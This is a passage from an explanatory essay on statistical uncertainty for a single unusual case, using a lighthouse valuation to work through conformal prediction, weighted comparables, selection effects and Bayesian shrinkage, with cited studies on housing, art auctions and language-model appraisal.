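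Their method starts from losses, which measure how badly a range did in each calibration case. Sorted by size, the $n$ losses divide the probability scale from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ gaps. The new case has an unknown chance of falling into each gap. For independent draws, however, the sizes of the gaps have a known distribution whatever the losses are: every way of dividing 1 into $n+1$ parts is equally likely. (Statisticians write this as Dirichlet(1, …, 1).) If we assume the worst possible loss within each gap, the expected loss on the new case is bounded by

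$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)},$$

where $U_i$ is the size of the $i$-th gap, $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest loss, and $\ell_{(n+1)}$ is the largest loss that could ever occur. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps the average of $L^+$ below the target. Snell and Griffiths choose a threshold that keeps $L^+$ itself below the target with a probability such as 95%.

For the lighthouse, the loss is 1 if the price is outside the range and 0 if it is inside. With the largest error as the threshold, all eight calibration losses are 0 and $L^+$ is the size of the last gap. Its average is 1/9, and it exceeds 20% with probability $0.8^8$, or about 0.17. The Beta law gave the same numbers, so for plain coverage the Bayesian version changes the interpretation but not the range. It is more useful for other losses, such as the money the bank loses when a price falls short, though the bank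 must then be able to state a maximum loss.

In a simulation with ten calibration cases, Snell and Griffiths aimed to keep the expected loss below 0.4. An ordinary conformal method missed this target in 20.9% of 10,000 trials, and theirs missed it in 0.1%. They had allowed for 5%, so their method was far more cautious than necessary, with an average loss of only 0.18. In an object-recognition task with 1,000 calibration photographs, their method missed the target in 5.1% of trials, compared with 43.8% for the ordinary method, and its answers contained only slightly more labels on average (3.04 instead of 2.93). The extra protection therefore requires less added caution when data is plentiful.

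### Coverage for one particular building

All of these guarantees hold on average across the cases that might arise, but the bank would rather have a 90% range for this particular lighthouse, given its location, age and condition.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose ranges for a drug's effect on blood pressure are right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. A young patient would reasonably want a stronger promise, namely that

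$$P(Y \in \hat{C}(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for practically every set of features $x$, where $Y$ is the outcome and $\hat{C}(X)$ the range.

Vovk, building on a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee a chosen level of coverage given a case's exact features for every possible distribution of the data. If a method does guarantee this at a level of 90%, then for nearly any case whose exact features have zero probability of recurring, its prediction set must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time, however much data the method has.

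The basic idea of the proof is to compare two worlds. Suppose a method gives a finite range for the lighthouse in our world. The second world is the same except that buildings almost identical to this lighthouse sell for prices far outside that range. If such buildings are rare enough, the sales records in the two worlds will almost certainly look the same, so the method will give the same range in both, and in the second world it will be wrong. Since the records can't rule out the second world, a method that has to work in every world can't give a finite range.

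The exception is a case that recurs exactly, such as one of many identical flats. The valuer can then use only sales of that kind of flat and, with enough of them, give a narrow range with a valid guarantee. Assumptions about the data can also help. Vovk mentions earlier work that achieves individual coverage by assuming a linear relationship with bell-shaped errors, and methods that assume prices vary smoothly with a building's features can approach it as the data grows.

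One compromise is to ask for coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. Barber and colleagues show that raising the overall coverage level achieves this and that nothing does substantially better. A method that misses at most $\alpha\delta$ of all cases misses at most a share $\alpha$ of any such group, even if every miss falls in that group. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the market, the bank would need 99% coverage overall, and at least 99 comparables for a finite range.

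The demand becomes manageable if the bank names a few groups in advance, such as towers and other buildings, and calibrates each separately. But every group needs its own calibration cases. If the eight comparables split into two groups of four, neither group supports a finite range with guaranteed coverage above 80%.

Much current research is on guarantees between these extremes. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes one approach, which requires coverage to be right on average after weighting cases by chosen functions of their features. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions another, which adds the assumption that the errors come from a mixture of distributions. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) calls the results for limited data mathematically less satisfying but potentially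 very useful in practice. None of these approaches can give the bank a guarantee for the lighthouse alone without an assumption about how the lighthouse relates to other buildings.

### When the new case is unlike the others

The rank argument also depends on exchangeability, the assumption most likely to fail for a novel case. People often ask for a special valuation because a building is odd, and the valuation error is likely to be larger for an odd building than for the ordinary ones used as its comparables.

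Even a moderate difference between the lighthouse and the comparables can make the range considerably less reliable. Suppose that errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones increasingly rare, and that the lighthouse's error is on average twice as large as the others'. The probability that its price falls inside the range set by the largest of the eight errors then drops from 89% to 70%. If the lighthouse is so unusual that its error is certain to be the largest of the nine, the probability is zero. The calculation of the range would be the same in each case, so it wouldn't show which probability applies.

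The stricter thresholds don't help with this, because they too assume that the new case comes from the same source as the comparables. They only guard against an unlucky draw of comparables. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) identifies the same assumption as the limit of Snell and Griffiths's method. Weighted versions of conformal prediction can correct for a difference between old and new cases, but only if someone can say how large it is.

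Exchangeability can fail for less obvious reasons too. If a valuer drops two comparables because their prices looked strange, the remaining errors will be too small. If all eight comparables sold during a calm market and the lighthouse sells in a crash, they are a poor guide even if they are all lighthouses.

### Learning from other small problems

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) supplements a small calibration set with data from other prediction problems of the same kind. For the lighthouse, these auxiliary tasks could be valuing windmills, chapels, water towers and other conversions, each with plenty of sales.

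The method first uses some of the tasks to train a model that predicts a task's error threshold from a handful of examples. It then checks these predictions on a second group of tasks and computes a single correction that makes the coverage right on average across them. For the new task, it predicts a threshold from the few available examples and adds the correction.

In one experiment on laboratory tests of chemical compounds, the model had 16 examples of each new test. Ordinary conformal prediction needs 19 examples for a finite 95% range, so its ranges were infinite. The new method gave finite ranges that contained the true value 97% of the time. They were still very wide, at 3.44 units on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten. At a nominal 90%, where the ordinary method also gives finite ranges with 16 examples, the new method reduced the average width from 3.28 to 2.62 units.

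The gain was larger when the model chose among ten image categories or ten types of relation between names in a sentence. At a target coverage of 95%, the ordinary method always listed all ten options. The new method listed an average of 3.8 image categories or 1.65 relations and still included the right one 95% of the time.

The added assumption is that the tasks are exchangeable, so that lighthouses are no more special among types of building than windmills or chapels are. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so coverage could be poor for lighthouses if it is high enough for windmills. The shortage of cases still matters, because the correction formula averages coverage over the calibration tasks plus an imaginary task with zero coverage. With $l$ calibration tasks, it can therefore never guarantee more than $l/(l+1)$ coverage. A finite 90% range needs at least nine types of building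 for calibration, plus others to train the model.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest error

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) addresses cases where the required confidence level is too high for the amount of data, such as a flood forecast that should fail less than once in a thousand times. Standard conformal prediction gives an infinite range in these cases. The paper's method gives a finite one by assuming a shape for the distribution of the largest errors.

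Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, shows that above a high enough threshold $u$ the errors of most distributions approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(S > y) \approx P(S > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $S$ is the error, $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ determines how slowly the probability of very large errors dies away. After estimating $\sigma$ and $\xi$ from the calibration errors above $u$, a forecaster can calculate a threshold beyond the largest error in the data.

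This estimate can be too low, so Pasche and colleagues recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a 99% range, one can take a 99.5% confidence interval for the error limit that 99.5% of cases stay below. The interval includes the true limit with probability 99.5%, and the new error is below that limit with probability 99.5%, so the range covers the new case with probability of about 99%. The argument holds if the confidence interval has its stated coverage, but that coverage depends on the Pareto approximation, which theory justifies only as the number of calibration cases grows.

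In their application to river flow, this approach gave better coverage than the ordinary method at high levels. It is much less suited to eight comparables. Suppose we fit the tail to the four largest errors of the lighthouse's comparables, which exceed the fourth smallest error, 0.113, by 0.194 on average. With $\xi = 0$ and a scale that matches this average, the 99% range is 0.42 to 2.40 million. With $\xi = 0.5$, which gives a heavier tail that matches the average equally well, the range is 0.27 to 3.65 million. Four errors are far too few to tell these tails apart, so most of the information in either range comes from the choice of $\xi$.

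## Which comparables should count, and for how much?

The ranges so far were calculated with equal weight on all eight comparables, which a valuer would rarely do. One might be a water tower on the same coast that sold last year, and another an inland barn that sold ten years ago. The valuer can drop the barn or give it less weight, and either choice changes both the range and its guarantee.

### How many cases are weighted comparables worth?

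Suppose a surveyor ranks the comparables by how closely they resemble the lighthouse. The two closest matches get a weight of 1, the next two 0.5, the next two 0.25 and the last two 0.1. If the errors are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

An ordinary average of $n$ errors has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the weighted comparables are as informative as

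$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{3.7^2}{2.645} \approx 5.2$$

equally weighted ones. This effective number of cases depends on how even the weights are, not on whether they are sensible. A surveyor who handed out the same eight weights by lot would also get 5.2.

The formula above is only a rule of thumb for ranges, especially when a few rare cases have very large weights. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of case has a weight of about 21 and all others about 0.99. The formula would reduce the number of cases by roughly a fifth, but in guarantees that depend on the largest weight, that number is effectively divided by 21.

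### A weighted range for the lighthouse

Weighted conformal prediction adds up the weights of past sales instead of counting their errors. The lighthouse also gets a weight, here 1, and its unknown error is treated as infinite. Starting with the sale that has the smallest error, the valuer adds up the weights until their share of the total weight, including the lighthouse's, reaches the nominal level.

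The comparables hold 3.7 of the total weight of 4.7, so no range can be finite above a nominal level of 3.7/4.7, or about 79%. With equal weights, the limit was 89%. The bank's 80% range, which was finite under that limit, is now infinite.

This ceiling depends on the sum of the weights, not the effective number. Doubling all eight weights would leave the effective number at 5.2 but raise the ceiling to 7.4/8.4, or 88%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by capping every weight at 1, so no past case counts for more than the new one.

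Below the ceiling, a lot depends on which comparables get the large weights. At a nominal 70%, the same eight weights can make the range narrower or much wider than equal weights do:

| Weights | 70% range (millions) |
|---|---|
| All equal | 0.72 to 1.39 |
| 0.1 each for the sales at 0.72 and 1.60 times the estimate | 0.76 to 1.31 |
| 1 for the sale at 1.60 times the estimate | 0.625 to 1.60 |

A surveyor who has already seen the eight errors can therefore get nearly any of these ranges by changing which buildings she considers similar.

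### What the weights have to get right

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced the weighted method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means that new cases have a different mix of features from past ones, but cases with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes. The correct weight for a case is then a likelihood ratio, which is how common its features are among new cases divided by how common they are among past ones.

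*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates this with two groups. For the bank, suppose that three quarters of past sales were chapels and one quarter towers, and that the buildings it now has to value have the opposite mix. Each chapel then gets a weight of 1/3 and each tower a weight of 3. If the eight comparables are six chapels and two towers, their weights add up to 8, but their effective number is only 3.4. The lighthouse is a tower, so it also gets a weight of 3, and the ceiling is 8/(8 + 3), or 73%. The more unusual the new case is among past sales, the larger its weight and the lower the ceiling.

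Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They drew test cases in a way that favored certain features, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary 90% ranges contained the truth 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions with weights than without them. It varied about as much as when they ran the ordinary method on a sample cut down to the effective number of cases.

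They knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. When they instead estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell new cases from past ones, average coverage was just as good (91.0%). But the classifier had hundreds of new cases to learn from, while the bank has only one, the lighthouse.

The other requirement, that the same features imply the same distribution of outcomes, can fail badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. At a 90% target, their prediction sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of patients from the data set used for calibration, but for only 21% to 25% of patients from a different hospital database. A coin toss would be right half the time, so this low coverage suggests that the same measurements were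 associated with different diagnoses in the two groups, which weights that correct the mix of patients can't fix.

### Weights without a known shift

Barber and colleagues start from weights that somebody fixes in advance, using whatever knowledge is available, and ask how much coverage can be lost if the cases differ in unknown ways. Let $d_i$ be the total variation distance between the error distributions of comparable $i$ and the new case, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For independent cases,

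$$P(\text{price in range}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

In the proof, we draw one of the nine buildings at random, using the weights as probabilities. Whatever the errors are, the drawn building's error exceeds the weighted limit with probability at most $\alpha$. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping the drawn building with the lighthouse leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the lighthouse's error also exceeds the limit with probability at most $\alpha$. If they aren't exchangeable, each comparable can add to that probability in proportion to its weight and its distance.

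Suppose the distances are 0.05 for the two closest matches, 0.1 for the next two, 0.2 for the two after that and 0.4 for the last two. Coverage could then fall by up to 33 percentage points with equal weights and 16 with the surveyor's. If the bank uses the largest error as its limit, the guaranteed coverage is 89 − 33 = 56% with equal weights and 79 − 16 = 63% with the surveyor's. The range is 0.625 to 1.60 million in both cases, so the surveyor's weights improve the guarantee without changing the range. But the bank can't measure these distances from eight sales and can only judge that some buildings are probably closer than others.

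Barber and colleagues tried the method on the 2020 American presidential election. They used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in the other 1,957, as a newsroom might on election night. They gave more weight to counties with similar populations and set the weights so that the effective number of cases was about 100. Unweighted 90% ranges contained the result in 74.3% of counties, and weighted ranges contained it in 82% to 84%. Weighting removed half of the shortfall from 90%, or slightly more, even though the researchers had to guess what makes two counties alike.

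The researchers measured similarity with data from 2016, so they could treat the weights as fixed before the election. If a method instead computes the weights from the features of the cases themselves, swapping the lighthouse with a chapel changes the weights, and the proof no longer holds. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) cites a result by Leying Guan that coverage can then be arbitrarily high or low, even on average and even if the cases are exchangeable. Guan adjusts the nominal level until average coverage is right again, while Hore and Barber center the weights on a random point near the new case rather than on the case itself. With either remedy, a very small neighborhood leaves too few effective cases and can make the range infinite.

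The surveyor's weights for the lighthouse also come from the buildings' features. Barber and colleagues' bound still applies, but its distances must then compare the errors expected given everything used to set the weights.

### Evidence from house prices

*Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) tested weighting on 26,362 sales of flats in Oslo. The weights fell with distance, to one half at 800 meters and one sixteenth at 1.6 kilometers. Across the city, ranges meant to contain the sale price 90% of the time did so close to 90% of the time, with or without weights. But when the error was the gap in kroner between price and estimate, unweighted ranges were too wide in some small squares of the city and too narrow in others, and weighting made coverage more even.

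Weighting hardly helped when a model predicted the high and low ends of the price range directly, because the model had already learned where prices are hard to predict. Measuring errors as a percentage of the estimate gave the narrowest ranges, with a typical width of 32% of the price. A valuer may therefore gain as much from a good measure of error as from careful weighting.

These results come from thousands of sales in a large city. The researchers divided the sales at random, so later sales could help set the range for earlier ones. Their formula also gives no weight to the new flat. That makes little difference with many comparables, but with eight it would produce a finite range at every nominal level, even levels that eight sales can't support.

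Where sales are few, location may be the wrong basis for choosing comparables. Hjort, Williams and Pensar (2024), in *Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market*, grouped 286 Norwegian municipalities by how their valuation errors were distributed, regardless of location. Sharing calibration data within these groups brought average coverage in each municipality closer to the target, particularly where sales were few. By this logic, the best comparables for setting the lighthouse's range are buildings that are equally hard to value, and these may not be the best ones for estimating its price. But the lighthouse has no past valuation errors, so someone has to decide which group it belongs to.

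A model can also learn which comparables to use. In *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal*, Popelier, Sarazin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose among nearby sales and estimate a price from a weighted average of those it chose. When limited to a few comparables, it beat using the nearest sales in four of five data sets from the United States, Brazil and France. The exception was Porto Alegre, where 30.5% of properties had exactly the same price as their nearest neighbor. Such near-duplicates make the nearest sale look like a very good guide to price, so a test with many of them reveals little about how well a method would appraise a building without a close match.

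### Language models with ten comparables

Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, gave three language models from 2024 up to ten comparables for each home and asked for a price and then a 90% range. They tested 1,000 homes in each of four markets. Ten comparables gave better estimates than three, and on average the best selection was five nearby homes plus five with similar features. With this selection, the ranges contained the price as often as shown here:

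| System | King County, US | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.6% | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Conventional model with conformal ranges | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

Good comparables clearly improved the estimates more than they improved the ranges. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's average error with ten nearby sales and a market report was 13.9%, about the same as the conventional model's 13.8%. The King County sales are a public data set, so the model may have seen some of the prices in training. Current models would probably give better estimates and ranges, but these figures don't show how much better.

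Comparables can agree closely and still be out of date. In Beijing, all three language models were off by about 40% on average, and the size of the error varied little from home to home. They were probably wrong in the same direction nearly every time, as one would expect if prices had moved since the comparables sold. Adding a market report to the same ten comparables reduced Llama 3.1's average error from 40% to 33%.

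Split conformal prediction needs only a language model's estimates and the sale prices, so a bank could apply it to any of these models. Geerts and colleagues write that conformal prediction would require access to a model's internals, but the split version does not.

### Expensive homes and works of art

*Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (2024) compares five conformal methods on 521 home sales and reports coverage separately for the most expensive quarter. The two methods with the widest average ranges covered these homes better. But the comparison groups homes by selling price, which is the outcome being predicted, so it has the same flaw as judging forecasts only after disasters. Grouping by estimated price would be fairer.

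Art is closer to the lighthouse than ordinary housing is, since each painting is unique and may not sell again for decades. Auction houses publish an expert's estimate before each sale, so researchers can compare experts with models. In *Biased Auctioneers*, Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict auction prices from images and other information about the works. When the network valued a work more highly than the auction house did, the work tended to sell for more relative to the house's estimate and was less likely to go unsold. The experts had therefore missed something they could have learned from past sales. Their errors also persisted for particular artists and auction houses, which made the errors partly predictable.

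The network helped most with artists whose prices were relatively low and similar to one another. Past sales are a weaker guide for expensive artists whose prices vary widely, and buyers would most like help with those artists. These results cover price estimates, not ranges, so they don't show whether a machine's uncertainty about a painting would be well calibrated.

A list of past sales also leaves out works that failed to sell. *Machines and Masterpieces* (Aubry, Kraeussl and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that a work was more likely to go unsold the further the auction house's estimate exceeded the network's valuation. The list therefore omits many of the cases in which the estimate was far too high. Suppose that two more buildings like the lighthouse were put on the market and found no buyer. If we count them as errors of unlimited size, the chance that the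 lighthouse sells for between 0.625 and 1.60 million falls from 89% to 8/11, or 73%.

### How selection makes a range look better supported

A valuer who looks at the errors before choosing the comparables can do much more damage. Suppose she drops the two buildings that sold for 0.72 and 1.60 times their estimates because those sales seem odd. The largest remaining error gives a range of 0.76 to 1.31 million, and with six comparables the usual formula gives a coverage of 6/7, or 86%. But that error is the sixth smallest of the original eight. If the lighthouse is exchangeable with all eight buildings, the true coverage is 6/9, or 67%.

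The gap grows with the number of sales she can choose from. If she looks through twenty and keeps the eight with the smallest errors, the formula still gives 89%, while the true probability is 8/21, or 38%. The file contains only the eight comparables that closely match the valuations, with no sign that she left out twelve others.

She can also mislead herself without dropping a single sale. Suppose she draws up three separate sets of eight comparables, each perfectly reasonable, and reports the narrowest of the three ranges. With independent errors from the same distribution, its average coverage is

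$$\int_0^1 (1-t^8)^3\,dt \approx 80\%,$$

although each set on its own would have given 89%. The widest of the three ranges would have 24/25, or 96%.

A language model that finds its own comparables for a lighthouse may arrive at a price first and then list sales that support it. Those sales would agree because the model selected them to fit, so their agreement would not be evidence about the price. Asking the model to justify its choices doesn't solve this, because almost any old building differs from a lighthouse in some way that could justify leaving it out.

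### Choosing before looking

The simplest safeguard is to write down the selection rule before anyone looks up the prices. For the lighthouse, the rule might include every converted tower, mill or chapel that came to market in the past ten years within 50 kilometers of the coast, and weight each one only by type, distance and date. If the valuer later finds a good reason to exclude a sale, such as that the buyer and seller were related, she can record the exclusion and show the range with and without that sale.

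The system must also choose comparables for each past sale as it does for the lighthouse, with the sale's price hidden and using only information available at the time. Popelier and colleagues did part of this for their French data, the only set with dates. They tested the model on the latest sales, let it draw comparables only from earlier ones, and set aside the first three years so that even early training sales had earlier sales to use as comparables. Their model also retrieves comparables by their features, without using their prices. Without such precautions, the past errors come from an easier task than the current one, and the resulting range will be too narrow.

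No rule settles which reference class is right, so the valuer can name several in advance and give a range for each. For the lighthouse, the classes might be towers only, all coastal conversions, and the full set with the surveyor's weights. The ranges need a common nominal level, which can be at most 80% because the smallest class has only four towers. If the ranges differ widely, the bank learns that its answer depends mainly on a judgment about similarity, and it can ask the surveyor about that judgment. Agreement is harder to interpret because the classes overlap. Two classes that share six of their eight comparables will usually give similar ranges, even if all six are poor guides to the lighthouse.

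## How much can a single case borrow from related cases?

A valuer who uses only the eight comparables ignores what she knows about every other building, but if she adds thousands of ordinary homes to the list, the eight hardly affect the estimate. Shrinkage is a compromise that starts with an estimate from the few closest cases and pulls it towards the average of a larger group of related cases. The pull is stronger when the close cases are few or noisy, and weaker when the related cases differ a lot from one another.

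### When something has never happened

Suppose the bank also worries that the sea will undermine the lighthouse. It finds records of 12 converted coastal towers, and the sea destroyed none of them within ten years. The observed frequency is 0%, but the actual risk is above zero, and any insurer would charge to cover it.

The usual Bayesian approach starts with a prior for the unknown rate in the form of a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. If the event then happens in $k$ of $n$ cases, the probability for the next case is

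$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The prior works like $a+b$ earlier cases, in $a$ of which the event happened, so its equivalent sample size is $a+b$. For the 12 towers, three priors give these answers:

| Prior | Equivalent sample size | Estimate after 0 of 12 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 7.1% | 21% |
| Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 50 | 1.6% | 5% |
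| No prior (exact method) | none | none | 22% |

Laplace's rule treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for someone who knows nothing about the rate, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. The third prior would suit a bank that knows the sea destroys about 2% of old coastal buildings in ten years and gives that knowledge the weight of 50 cases. The exact method uses only the data. Its limit is 22% because, at that rate, all 12 towers would still survive about 5% of the time.

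If the building is worth 1 million, the expected loss is 71,000, 38,000 or 16,000, depending on the prior. Data from the 12 towers can't establish which figure is right.

More towers would help reconcile the estimates less than one might expect. After $n$ towers without a loss, Laplace's rule gives $1/(n+2)$ and the Jeffreys prior gives $0.5/(n+1)$. As $n$ grows, the first estimate approaches twice the second, although both priors are meant to express ignorance. Laplace's rule and the third prior would come within 10% of each other only after about 480 towers without a loss.

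Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that the chance is far greater for someone who understands what causes the days and seasons. The bank might get similar knowledge from a survey of the cliff, an expert or a language model. Someone then has to decide how many cases that knowledge should count as.

### Correcting a noisy average

On average, the eight comparables sold for 3.9% more than the system's estimates (the mean log ratio of price to estimate is 0.039). Should the bank raise its valuation of the lighthouse to 1.039 million?

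That depends on how much the system's average error really differs between types of building. Let $X$ be the average error observed for one type, $V$ its sampling variance and $\theta$ the true average error for that type. Suppose that the true averages for all types follow a bell curve with mean $M$ and variance $\tau^2$. The best estimate of $\theta$, in terms of expected squared error, is then

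$$\hat\theta = M + (1-B)(X-M), \qquad B = \frac{V}{V+\tau^2}.$$

The shrinkage factor $B$ is the fraction of the distance from $X$ to $M$ that the estimate moves. For the comparables, $V$ is 0.0623/8, or about 0.0078. If the system is right on average over all types, and the types typically differ by 0.05, then $B$ is 0.76. The estimated error shrinks from 0.039 to 0.009, and the bank should value the lighthouse at 1.009 million.

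The formula shrinks estimates less for groups with more data, because $V$ is smaller for those groups. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, applied it to toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate expected from its residents' ages, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first figure to 3.5% but the second only to 19%, so the top city dropped well down the list.

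### Learning the prior from the other cases

The lighthouse calculation assumed values for $M$ and $\tau$. A hierarchical model treats them as unknown too, and estimates them from all the groups together. In a fully Bayesian version, $M$ and $\tau$ have their own priors. In empirical Bayes, which Herbert Robbins developed in the 1950s, the statistician estimates the prior from the data and then uses it as if it were known.

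This works because the observed averages vary partly from sampling noise, with variance $V$, and partly from real differences, with variance $\tau^2$. If we know how much noise to expect, we can attribute the remaining variation to real differences.

Efron and Morris demonstrated the method on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average, the share of attempts that produce a hit, from his first 45 attempts in the 1970 season and predicted his average for the rest of the season. They first transformed the averages so that each had a sampling variance of about 1. For $k$ players with transformed averages $X_i$ and mean $\bar X$, they estimated the shrinkage factor as

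$$\hat B = \frac{k-3}{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2} = 0.791.$$

Nearly four fifths of the variation between players was therefore noise, and each prediction kept about a fifth of the player's distance from the mean. The total squared error fell from 17.56 for the raw averages to 5.01 for the shrunken ones, and the shrunken prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

James and Stein had proved in 1961 that, for three or more averages with bell-shaped noise, a rule of this kind has a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. The result holds even if the quantities are unrelated, though the gain is then usually small. It applies only to the total error, so some individual estimates can get worse.

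### Borrowing a spread for the lighthouse

For a range, the bank needs to know how much the errors vary as well as their average. The logarithms of the eight ratios have a standard deviation of 0.25. Suppose that log errors follow a bell curve, and use the standard noninformative prior, which adds almost nothing to the data. A 90% range for the next log error is then

$$0.039 \pm 1.895 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac18},$$

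where 1.895 comes from Student's $t$ distribution with 7 degrees of freedom. This gives a price between 0.63 and 1.72 million. Conformal prediction could give no finite 90% range from eight sales, and the normal model gives one only because it assumes a shape for the errors beyond the largest one observed.

The bank also has thousands of sales of ordinary homes, for which the system's log errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. It can include this figure as if it came from $\nu_0$ additional observations. The combined variance is

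$$s^2 = \frac{\nu_0 \times 0.10^2 + 7 \times 0.25^2}{\nu_0 + 7},$$

and the $t$ distribution now has $\nu_0+7$ degrees of freedom. The range depends heavily on $\nu_0$:

| Borrowed spread | Counted as | 90% range (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 observations | 0.63 to 1.72 |
| Ordinary homes, 0.10 | 2 observations | 0.67 to 1.61 |
| Ordinary homes, 0.10 | 10 observations | 0.75 to 1.44 |
| Ordinary homes, 0.10 | 50 observations | 0.83 to 1.30 |
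| Other unusual buildings, 0.25 | 10 observations | 0.66 to 1.65 |

With ten borrowed observations, the range narrows to 0.75 to 1.44 million. The narrower range is justified only if the system misjudges unusual buildings no more than ordinary ones, and the eight comparables suggest that it misjudges them more. Even if the figure of 0.10 came from just ten observations, eight sales with the same underlying error would show a spread of at least 0.25 only about 1 time in 200.

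The last row assumes the bank instead found other unusual buildings, such as windmills and chapels, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 0.25. These buildings are much more relevant, but they barely narrow the range. Most of the narrowing in the rows above came from assuming smaller errors, and only a little from having more observations.

A hierarchical model could make the choice of $\nu_0$ less arbitrary. If the bank has errors for many types of building, it can estimate how much the spread of those errors differs between types. The more similar the spreads are, the more weight the other types should get. The bank still has to decide which types belong in the model.

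### What happens to the exceptional case

The main objection to shrinkage is that it lowers the average error over many cases but can make the estimate for an exceptional case worse. The standard example is Roberto Clemente, the best hitter among the 18 baseball players. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts, shrinkage predicted .290 for the rest of the season, and he hit .346. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Pérez (2026) trace what Efron named the "Clemente problem" to the normal model, which pulls every player towards the mean by a fixed proportion. Assuming a larger $\tau$ doesn't solve this, because it weakens the pull on average players too.

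The objection is named after Clemente, but his case supports it only weakly. The shrunken prediction was .056 too low and his raw average was .054 too high, so shrinkage made the prediction only slightly worse. Efron and Morris calculate a more serious theoretical worst case, in which shrinkage with 18 players makes the expected squared error for a single player 4.6 times that of his raw average.

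Ranges have the same weakness. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, note that ranges from such models can have about the right coverage on average over groups but much lower coverage for a group far from the others. If the noise and the real differences have equal variance and the model is exactly right, its 90% ranges contain the true value 98% of the time for a group in the middle, 63% for a group two standard deviations from the middle, and 25% for one three standard deviations away.

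One way to protect exceptional cases is to limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate, which Efron and Morris call limited translation. When they allowed a shift of at most 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's prediction rose to .351, close to the truth. This limit reduces the worst-case factor from 4.6 to about 1.5 and keeps 80% of the expected savings. In the actual season, though, its total squared error was about 5.8, compared with 5.0 for full shrinkage. With a looser limit, Clemente's prediction was .334 and the total error fell to 4.5.

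Limiting shrinkage can also make a prediction worse. Thurman Munson started the season at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage predicted .244, but the tighter limit kept the prediction at .218. A limit improves the prediction if a player really is exceptional but worsens it if he was merely unlucky, and 45 attempts are too few to tell which is true. Efron and Morris knew from Clemente's earlier seasons that he was exceptional.

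Pericchi and Pérez prefer to change the prior. A normal (bell-curve) prior makes extreme values so improbable that the model attributes most of an extreme result to chance. A prior with heavier tails makes real exceptions more plausible. With a double exponential prior, the pull towards the mean grows only up to a limit, much as in limited translation. With a Cauchy prior, which has even heavier tails, the pull weakens again as a result gets more extreme, until the group has almost no effect on the estimate. Near the mean, both priors pull slightly harder than the normal prior does. In the baseball data, the 80% ranges from the heavy-tailed models contained Clemente's later average, but those from the normal model did not.

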